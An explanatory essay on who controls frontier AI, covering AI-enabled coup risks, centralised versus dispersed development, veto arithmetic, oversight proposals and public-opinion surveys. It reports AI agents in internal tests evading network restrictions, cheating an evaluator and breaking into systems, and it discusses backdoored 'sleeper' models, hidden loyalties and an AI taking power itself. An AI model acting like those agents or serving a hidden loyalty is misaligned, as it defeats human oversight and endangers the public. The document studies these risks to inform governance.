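A president therefore faces more checks than Musk does at SpaceX, but he also has far more power. Musk can change one company's chatbot, while Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth tried to make private contractors abandon the company too. Anthropic had the money to fight both orders in two courts at once, and it has so far won in only one of them. Under proposals for a single public AI project, a president would control the most capable systems as well as who may sell AI to the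 government.

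## Arguments for and against control by one, by few and by many

A president who gives an unlawful order needs soldiers and officials to carry it out, and some may refuse. People who run AI companies depend on others too, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when the staff threatened to leave. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. If that is right, leaving the most capable systems in one person's hands becomes much more dangerous, though spreading them widely has its own dangers.

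### Ruling without other people's cooperation

The argument has three premises. A ruler needs people to fight, police, keep records and collect taxes, so nobody can seize or hold a country alone. AI will eventually do most of this work as well as people do. And whoever controls the AI can make it obey them rather than the law. If all three are true, a small group or even one person could take power in an established democracy.

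A head of state or a general could seize power by replacing his staff with AI systems that obey only him. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse or warn someone, but a weapon built to obey its commander will fire. Officials could defend each replacement as cheaper or faster than employing people. He would not have to replace everyone, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

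No government has come close to this, though weapons that kill without a human decision were one of the two uses Anthropic refused the American military. AI is also not obedient enough at present. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. During internal tests, the agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of OpenAI's and another company's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Anyone planning a coup with such agents could not be sure they would obey.

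This is not very reassuring, because he might try anyway. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that such a person would have to trust AI to seize power for him and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, he would have made it much easier for the AI to take power for itself.

The paper's second route is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to secretly serve him while still passing every test. The army or the civil service might then buy it. If the model also helped build later models, it could pass the same loyalty on to them.

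Experiments support part of this. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a hidden aim that other researchers had trained into a model. Three of four teams found it. The fourth, like most customers, had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. A loyalty to one person would be harder to plant than a simple trigger, because the model would have to recognise when to act on it. But Grok's searches for Musk's opinions in 2025 suggest that a model can come to favour its owner even when nobody intends it.

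Exclusive access is the remaining route. A few executives or officials could use a very capable system before anyone else had it, to plan, persuade people, break into computers or design weapons. The lead in AI changes often, which suggests that such an advantage would not last long. But public rankings mainly cover released models, and a company may have a better one that outsiders have never tested.

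Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. The least certain step in the argument is that people would hand over so much of the work of government before someone stopped them. Soldiers, officials and legislators would have to accept being replaced, and today they can still refuse. Rules on military AI are therefore easier to make now than they would be after most of those people had been replaced.

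### Whether a lead in AI research feeds on itself

The first company with an AI system that can do AI research could use it to build a better one, which would then do the research faster. Stuart Russell used the same reasoning in his testimony about a growing lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a point at which the first project to build AGI would determine what happened next in the world. The project could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. The essay calls this speculative and says that it depends on how fast and how large progress is, and on how few people control it.

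An invented example illustrates the disagreement about whether a small lead in AI grows or shrinks. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's ability also doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next four take 9, 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months. A rival that is always three months behind starts a quarter of a doubling behind and ends up about four fifths of a doubling behind. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the one before, progress slows, and by the fifth doubling the rival is only about a twentieth of a doubling behind.

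A lead can therefore come to matter more without getting longer. This happens only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and nobody knows whether that will remain true. Researchers also need chips and time to run experiments, and faster thinking doesn't supply either. Rivals can hire away staff, study a released product and copy published methods. They have caught up repeatedly so far, but mostly while people were still doing the research, so past changes of lead are weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of it.

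### The case for fewer hands

People who want fewer developers usually start with the danger of a race between them. A company that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so all of them test less than they would like. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes how the expectation of a single winner makes this worse. Someone who believes that the first AGI will decide the future will try to build it first and will compromise on safety only as much as winning requires, but he can't tell how much that is because he doesn't know how close his rivals are.

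The heads of the leading companies said in September 2026 that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone, which is good evidence of the pressure to race. A single Western project would end the race among those companies but not the race with China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the effect on that race unclear. Combining the companies' computers might speed the United States up, other changes might slow it down, and China might speed up in response. Regulation might also reduce racing without merging the companies.

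Security is another reason to have fewer developers. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its safeguards. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company met even the third of five security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND. Resisting a foreign intelligence service requires the fourth or fifth. At those levels, staff may have to work in windowless rooms without their own phones and let investigators examine their finances. A company that adopted such rules alone would struggle to recruit, but a government project could impose them on everyone.

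Forethought is less sure that one project would be safer from theft. A single project would have fewer systems to guard but not necessarily fewer parts that could fail, and its value as a target might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Several Soviet spies worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite its strict secrecy.

Having fewer developers also means fewer people can make a disastrous decision. If one reckless release could do irreparable harm, each additional developer adds to the danger even if most are careful. On the other hand, one careful company among several can share a safety method it discovers, or publish evidence that a common training method is dangerous. A single project that made a mistake would have no competitor to point it out.

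### A US-led allied project

Belfield makes an unusually detailed case for centralisation. He proposes a partnership between the American government, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading AI and chip companies. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model as a pilot and expand if the pilot went well. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips mainly or only to the partnership. Private developers could join it, build on its models or make smaller models of their own.

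His case depends on the cost of training. If the largest training runs reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only the biggest companies, national governments or an alliance will be able to afford them. He ranks these three on seven qualities. The alliance comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to a debate rather than an answer.

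He also concedes the main objection, which is that the partnership would take the world outside China "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He calls this an additional concentration of power. He replies that rising costs have already left frontier AI to a handful of companies, so wide dispersal is not the realistic alternative to his proposal. This is a good answer to anyone who compares the partnership with an open market of hundreds of developers. It is a weaker answer to someone who would keep the four projects, because four companies can still compete and refuse to cooperate with one another.

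How the partnership would be governed is a bigger difficulty. Belfield considers voting by the member states but thinks it more likely that the American government would decide and only notify or consult the others. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard. American control undermines his claim that the project would be more legitimate because several democratic governments had formed it. Most of those governments would have no vote, and their citizens could not remove the American president who made the decisions.

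Allies could threaten to withdraw, and some supply what the project needs. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Their threat would be strong while the partnership was still buying chips but much weaker after training, because an ally that left could not take the finished model back. Belfield wants Congress and the courts to oversee the project, but in the Anthropic dispute Congress did little and two courts disagreed.

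A company that disliked the government's terms would also have nowhere else to build a frontier model. Belfield's plan still leaves some competition at a later stage, because the partnership could license its finished models to companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt them and sell access. Customers would then have several suppliers, though all would depend on the same underlying model.

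### The case for dispersal

*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that power corrupts whoever governs a single dominant project, however good their intentions. It concludes that which institution runs such a project could be the highest-stakes constitutional question in history, and that having several projects would relieve much of the worry. Forethought is more cautious. It considers the overall effect of centralising Western AI very unclear, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends working to improve whichever arrangement exists, whether one project or several.

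Rivalry between AI developers helps because each can resist the others. A company can hire a rival's unhappy researchers, expose its lies and serve the customers it mistreats. More importantly, anyone who tried to seize power with AI would face opponents with AI nearly as good. This depends on the rivals being close behind and willing to act. Four companies that want the same government contract, for example, may not resist that government.

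Rivalry among a few companies still leaves most people with no say. Open models give more people control, because others can change them and the developer can't withdraw them later. They also let independent researchers examine a model for hidden loyalties. But they spread the software more widely than the computing power. A small firm might run a few copies of an open frontier model, while a company with large data centres could run a million. Open models therefore protect people well against losing access to AI, but less well against an opponent that has far more of it.

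Control by many increases the risk of misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI could let a single motivated person do harm that once took a team of experts and a lot of money, such as developing a biological weapon. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close a user's account. It loses that ability when it publishes the weights, and users can remove many of the model's safeguards with further training.

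How much harm wide access to powerful AI does depends on whether other people's AI can undo the damage. A model that finds flaws in software can also help its users repair them, so wide access may help defenders as much as attackers. But a dangerous virus can spread for months before anyone has a vaccine, however many people own a good model. One can therefore reasonably favour open release for some capabilities and oppose it for others, or favour publishing a model only after defenders have had time to prepare.

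### More developers and more veto holders

An example with invented numbers separates two remedies that people often treat as one. Suppose that five people each control their own frontier system, and that each has a 5 percent chance of gravely misusing it, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent.

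Now suppose that there is only one system, and that three people must consent before anyone can use it in a dangerous way. Each of them wrongly consents 5 percent of the time, again independently. The chance that all three do is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent.

That is one in 8,000, even if someone is always asking for permission. The chance that somebody misuses AI rises with the number of developers and falls with the number of veto holders.

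Five developers could still be the better choice despite the 23 percent chance of misuse, because that figure doesn't measure how bad the misuse would be. The expected number of misusers is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, five times the figure for a single developer without veto holders. Five developers are therefore better if competition reduces the harm from each misuse to less than a fifth of what a monopolist could do. That seems quite possible for an attempted coup, which the four other companies could help resist, but unlikely for a deadly virus.

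Independence matters even more for the veto holders. Suppose that each still errs 5 percent of the time, but that in 2 percent of cases something misleads or pressures all three at once. The chance of wrongful consent rises from 0.0125 percent to just over 2 percent, about 160 times as high. If every error has a shared cause, the chance is 5 percent, the same as with one veto holder, so the second and third add nothing.

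| Arrangement | Chance of misuse if errors are independent | If every error has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 5% | 5% |
| Five separate controllers | 23% that at least one does | 5%, but all five at once |
| One system, three people must consent | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Five systems, three people must consent to each | 0.06% that at least one goes wrong | 5%, but all five at once |

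Shared causes are easy to find. Three veto holders may own shares in the same company, fear the same chief executive or rely on the same false report. OpenAI's Foundation and its business have nearly the same directors, so their two boards are closer to one veto holder than two. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that failures may become correlated when important institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. If all three veto holders asked the same model for advice and it had a hidden loyalty, it could mislead them together.

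Vetoes can also block good proposals. If each of three people refuses 10 percent of good proposals, together they will block 27 percent. And a veto protects people only when refusing is the safe choice. If three people had to agree before anyone could shut down a dangerous system, and each wrongly refused 5 percent of the time, the shutdown would fail 14 percent of the time. Any one of them should therefore be able to stop a system, but restarting it should need everyone's consent.

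Belfield describes a technical way to share a veto as part of a separate proposal for controlling chips. The chips for a training run would start working only after every party had approved the run with a cryptographic signature. This system could give a single project's allies real power over it, which his partnership does not. But chipmakers would first have to build the feature into their products, and approval before training would not control what anyone did with the finished model.

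### *Who Can Say No?*

In October 2026, soon after the AI companies called for a slower pace, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote a paper that focuses more on who could make a company slow down or stop than on how many developers there are. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop harmful action while doing so can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that ability. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing or publishing a report as control.

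This is narrower than the power to decide how a company builds and releases AI. Musk, for example, has plenty of power over Grok but little of the accountability in the definition. The paper also distinguishes technical control, meaning that a system can be stopped, from institutional control, meaning that someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. It discusses only institutional control, which it acknowledges is useless without technical control.

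They want every company, investor and government involved in frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer would name a person, give a date and include a number that others could measure. It would also describe a stop that someone had used or tested, or state that nobody had used or tested one.

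On the second question, the paper found no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop any of its activities, although the European Commission now has that power in Europe. The paper proposes giving embedded evaluators like Anthropic's their own funding and the authority to halt the largest training runs, the release of very capable models and the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

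The third question is about time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A person with a veto could not have used it well between those dates. The authors therefore want each company to publish how long a new system took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. They concede that neither number measures safety, because a long review can be a bad one, but a growing gap between the two would be a useful warning that checking was falling behind.

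A company could begin by just publishing its answers, which wouldn't require it to slow down or reveal anything about its models. Contracts that gave outsiders real power to stop the company would come next, and eventually laws. The first step is easy because it requires so little, but it also changes little for that reason. A company could honestly answer that nobody outside it has the power to stop it, and then carry on.

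### Fifty older mechanisms

The paper supports its proposal with 50 rules, offices and customs from other fields, including the Roman tribunes' veto, the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and the rule that halts share trading when prices fall too fast. Grouped by main label, 14 concern people inside an organisation who can refuse, 13 concern outside checks, 10 concern speed, 5 concern publicity, and 8 illustrate the whole argument.

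The list shows that institutions with very different work have found it useful to let someone say no. It gives weaker support to the paper's claim that almost every mechanism began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The table gives the idea behind each mechanism and a reference, but not how it began. At least one mechanism clearly doesn't fit the claim, because the 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites needed both governments' agreement.

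The paper also uses examples chosen to illustrate its principles, so they cannot show how often such rules fail. It acknowledges this, calling the mechanisms "principles, not proof", and lists ways AI differs from the older cases. AI moves faster, crosses borders and can do irreversible damage. Unlike a bridge or a bank account, a capable system might also understand the checks on it and plan around them.

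### Veto holders who cannot or will not refuse

Several of the fifty examples are failures, and they support the most serious objection to the proposal, which is that a named veto holder may be powerless or may be captured and serve the organisation she is meant to check. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and the auditor signed its misleading accounts. The American aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

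Other supervisors have power and don't use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's directors did use their power that year when they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but they agreed to his return within days.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays her pension. They would pay supervisors from a common fund and stop the company's chief executive from dismissing them. This would deal with the most obvious kinds of capture, but the supervisor would still need the company's help to understand its systems. Many qualified people have also worked for an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that every checker needs another checker. They also disclose their own interest, as three of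 the four work on tools for reviewing decisions.

Naming one person can also make matters worse. A company could blame her for a disaster she had no real chance of preventing. If she faced heavy punishment for every mistake, she might refuse everything, like a surgeon who turns away the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. The paper proposes judging her by how she reached a decision rather than how it turned out.

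Its demand that the supervisor's power to stop the work be tested is more useful, because a test can expose a supervisor who has no such power. A company could let her halt a real training run for a day while outsiders checked that the work had stopped. That would not show whether she could keep a run halted for months if investors, staff and a government all wanted it to continue.

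## Surveys, open letters and experiments in public decision-making

The supervisors in *Who Can Say No?* would mostly be independent experts, and Americans trust independent experts with AI more than they trust companies or governments. For a survey sponsored and published by Anthropic (2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 or over in the United States online in November and December 2025. Forty-three percent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government, 20 percent for international bodies, 19 percent for state and local government, and 15 percent for AI companies. Anthropic cited its own policy proposals alongside the results, but it had little reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself.

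On 30 April 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers guessed at whether people want humanity's future in Musk's hands. No published survey seems to have asked that question. Pollsters have asked about trust in particular executives, in companies and in governments, and about support for regulation, and the answers vary a good deal.

### Trust in Musk, Altman and other executives

The closest match to the judge's guess is a poll that the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published in August 2026. They asked 1,088 Americans "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine executives. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that 70 percent did not trust Musk, 69 percent did not trust Altman and 71 percent did not trust Zuckerberg. The judge was right that many people distrust Musk, but nearly as many distrust Altman.

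All the poll's respondents were between 18 and 34. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) left this out and presented the poll next to figures for all American adults, so it looked like a national result. Older people may be less hostile, since they were less worried about AI in other surveys.

The poll also seems to have given respondents no way to say they had no opinion. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reported that 35 percent trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella and 65 percent did not, which totals 100 percent. About 76 percent distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, more than distrusted Musk, although Amodei is much less famous. Some respondents probably said they distrusted him because they had never heard of him.

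The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, published a January 2026 survey of about 1,800 people's overall opinions of Altman. Twenty-six percent were favourable, 30 percent were unfavourable and 44 percent had no opinion. The survey question was not about trusting him with AI, but the result suggests that much of the distrust in the CNBC poll was weakly held.

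Results from the same campaign group also vary a lot. A poll published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025) the previous June found that 14 percent had a favourable opinion of Altman, 50 percent had an unfavourable one and 36 percent were not sure. His critics are unlikely to have fallen from half the public to under a third in seven months, so differences in the samples or methods probably explain much of the change. The group presumably paid for both polls and had an interest in publishing bad news about technology executives.

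### The jury pool in Oakland

The judge had some evidence of her own from jury selection on 27 April, three days before her remark, when she and the lawyers spent five hours questioning 40 prospective jurors from the San Francisco Bay Area. Atkins (2026) reported in *Musk-OpenAI Jury Picked As Tech Billionaire Faces Juror Heat* that many of them criticised Musk and that one called him a "world-class jerk". TAG24's *Elon Musk's legal battle with OpenAI launches jury selection* reported that a retiree said Musk didn't care about people, and that Altman's name was familiar but provoked no strong opinions.

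The judge told Musk's lawyers that day that many people did not like their client, Local News Matters reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) reported that she said the same about Altman. She dismissed only one person for bias, a man who said he could not put aside his feelings about Musk. She refused the lawyers' other requests to dismiss people on those grounds because she believed those people would judge the case fairly.

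A pool of 40 people from one liberal region cannot represent the country. Several prospective jurors were also angry at Musk for his work for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, a reason unrelated to AI. Disliking his politics is different from objecting to anyone having so much control over AI, though his time in government may have shown people what he does with power.

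### Trust in companies and governments

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Sixty-seven percent had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively.

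The party with less confidence in the government on AI changed between 2024 and 2026, which the overall figure does not show. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence. In 2026, under President Trump, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did. People seem to have been judging whoever was in power as much as government itself. A proposal to put AI under public control would therefore probably gain some supporters and lose others with each change of president.

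Public opinion of AI companies has also become more partisan. In Axios's annual survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Pew found a similar gap, with 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacking confidence in AI companies.

Distrust of AI companies is partly distrust of institutions in general. When Gallup (2026) polled Americans in June 2026, only 20 percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, but even fewer, 9 percent, had that much confidence in Congress.

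### Support for regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, even though most doubt that the government can do it well. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) report two of the most recent academic surveys. The table compares their results with those of surveys by Anthropic and CNBC. All four took place in the United States.

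| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of AI's risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | Strict 59%, minimal 25% |
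| Anthropic, November–December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 or over | Whether the government should be involved in AI's development and regulation | Yes 71% |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026, 1,088 people aged 18–34 | Who should set the rules for AI | Federal government 40%, independent expert body 36%, no regulation 8% |

Far more people wanted regulation than opposed it, however pollsters asked the question. Annenberg found that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans favored more regulation. But regulation can mean anything from privacy rules to a ban on new models, and only some kinds would change who controls a company. When Anthropic asked people to choose three ways of making sure AI serves humanity, 47 percent picked making companies legally liable for harm. Twenty-nine percent picked independent watchdogs with real power, the option closest to the outside vetoes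 that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

Surveys outside the United States have found similar results, though some used weaker questions. Lahiri cited a European Commission survey in which 84 percent of people in the EU agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Few people would disagree with that statement, and it does not specify who should do the managing.

### How far the wording moves the answer

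In Anthropic's survey, 71 percent of respondents wanted the government to be involved in AI, but only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the 51-point gap. A politician could quote the first figure to argue that the public wants government control, while an AI company could quote the second to argue that it doesn't. The survey's large sample reduced its margin of error to 0.6 points, but it doesn't prevent this kind of selective quotation.

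A question's wording can change which institution people appear to trust more. Anthropic found that people trusted AI companies less than the federal government to make decisions about AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) instead asked whom Americans trusted to use AI responsibly, and AI companies scored higher than the federal government, though their net score was still −14, meaning more people distrusted than trusted them. The samples were different, so wording may not explain the whole reversal. The two results are compatible, since someone can trust a company to use its own product responsibly without wanting it to decide how everyone else lives with AI.

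In the Pew survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In Anthropic's survey, only 27 percent put slowing development for safety among their three preferred measures. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still think liability would help more than a slowdown, so neither figure alone shows how many people would support a pause.

### Protesters and the employees' letter

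A protest or an open letter can show what an organised group wants and how much its members care, but it is a poor guide to how many people agree with them. Bloomberg Government reported that about 25 demonstrators came to the Oakland courthouse on the day of jury selection. Some belonged to Tesla Takedown, which has organised protests against Musk nationwide, and others to QuitGPT, which has protested at OpenAI's offices. They called their event "Everyone Sucks Here". The surveys suggest that many people share their distrust of both men, but no survey has measured how many share their objection to choosing between them.

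*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July 2026 letter about competitive pressure, had far more signatories, with more than 1,100 from AI companies at its launch. The subscribers cited the letter in their lawsuit.

The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of AI employees. If the companies had 20,000 employees between them (an invented figure) and everyone who agreed with the letter signed it, 1,100 signatures would mean 5.5 percent of staff supported it. If only one supporter in ten signed, there would be 11,000 supporters, or 55 percent. Some employees who agreed might have kept quiet for fear of their managers, while others might have signed because their friends did.

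The letter is still good evidence of the pressure inside these companies, because its signatories work there. Many of them also risked something by signing, such as a promotion or the value of their shares. The reasons they give for their view of what the industry should do deserve attention, but their jobs do not make them representative of the people AI will affect, most of whom work elsewhere.

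### Commentary on the trial and a defence of founders

Some writers treated the trial as a dispute between rich men in which everyone else was a spectator. Oakland Review of Books' *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (2026) opens with the historical photographs on the same floor as the courtroom. Visitors first pass pictures of Standard Oil, Chevrolet and Clorox. The dock workers, launderers and mechanics who built the area's industries appear further down the hall, unnamed. The comparison with OpenAI's researchers is effective, because they also appeared in the founders' emails mainly as people to recruit or keep.

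The worry also appears on the right. *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, a column published by the conservative site The Blaze before the trial, argued that concentrating so much power in a few corporations or in government raises hard questions about whose values AI systems will carry and who will answer for their failures. The column did not assume that moving control from companies to the state would solve the problem, which fits the public's low trust in both.

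Defenders of founder-led companies reply that someone has to be able to make unpopular decisions. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, argued in his 2024 essay *Founder Mode* that founders often damage their companies when they follow the usual advice to hire good managers and leave them alone. Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's employees in 2019 that without voting control he would probably have lost his job in 2006, when he turned down Yahoo's offer to buy the company. Facebook was later worth hundreds of times that offer.

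Graham and Zuckerberg both have a personal interest in the argument. Graham invests in founders, and Altman succeeded him as head of Y Combinator. But Zuckerberg's example is fair, since a board that answered to impatient investors might well have sold the company. An AI founder could use his control to delay a profitable model that he thought unsafe. The same control would also let him release one over everyone's objections, whereas Zuckerberg's refusal to sell in 2006 mainly risked his own and his shareholders' money.

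### The 2023 experiment with Claude's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, tried letting members of the public help write a model's rules. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles written by its staff. During training, a model compared possible answers with these principles and learned to prefer those that fitted best. The two organisations recruited about 1,000 American adults to produce another list, choosing them to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region.

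The participants used Polis, an online tool for large discussions, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements for others to vote on. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers supplied some statements to start the discussion and removed new ones that were hateful, repetitive or off topic.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The organisers identified statements with broad support using a score that roughly multiplies the share of each group that agrees. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 99 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other agree, the score is only about 0.40. A large group therefore could not simply outvote a smaller one. Neither putting the common good before individual rights nor putting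 individual liberty first passed this test.

Staff merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions the training method could use, mostly beginning "Choose the response that". About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two models, one on each list, and compared them. They did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human judges found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, particularly disability and physical appearance. Their answers reflected similar political views. The experiment showed that public input need not make a model worse, but because the models differed so little, it did not show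 how a company would respond if the public wanted something very different.

Anthropic kept the final decision. Participants voted on statements, but the organisers decided which to remove, how much agreement was enough and how to word the resulting principles. The new model was for research, and nothing obliged Anthropic to release it or use the principles in its products. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff with comments from outside experts.

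### Later experiments

Other companies ran similar experiments. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum in 2023 with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts before giving their opinions on how chatbots should behave. This method is slower than Polis, but it lets people who have never thought about a subject learn about it before they answer. Meta remained free to decide what to do with the results.

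In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence AI's rules. In August 2025, it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank different answers to sensitive questions. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and drafted changes where the two differed. It adopted some of these changes and rejected others, including one that it turned down because of the risk of mass persuasion, which would have allowed more political content tailored to individual users. That was probably sensible, but it also shows that OpenAI could overrule the participants.

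Anthropic has since consulted many more people but given them less to decide. It ran a national survey, which it plans to repeat regularly and extend to other countries, and used an AI interviewer to ask 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears. The answers may influence its policies, but nobody in either project voted on a rule for Claude. Claude users are also likely to be friendlier to AI than the general public.

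In both the 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 exercise, the companies asked people how a model should behave, but not whether to release it, how fast to build the next one or who should run the company.
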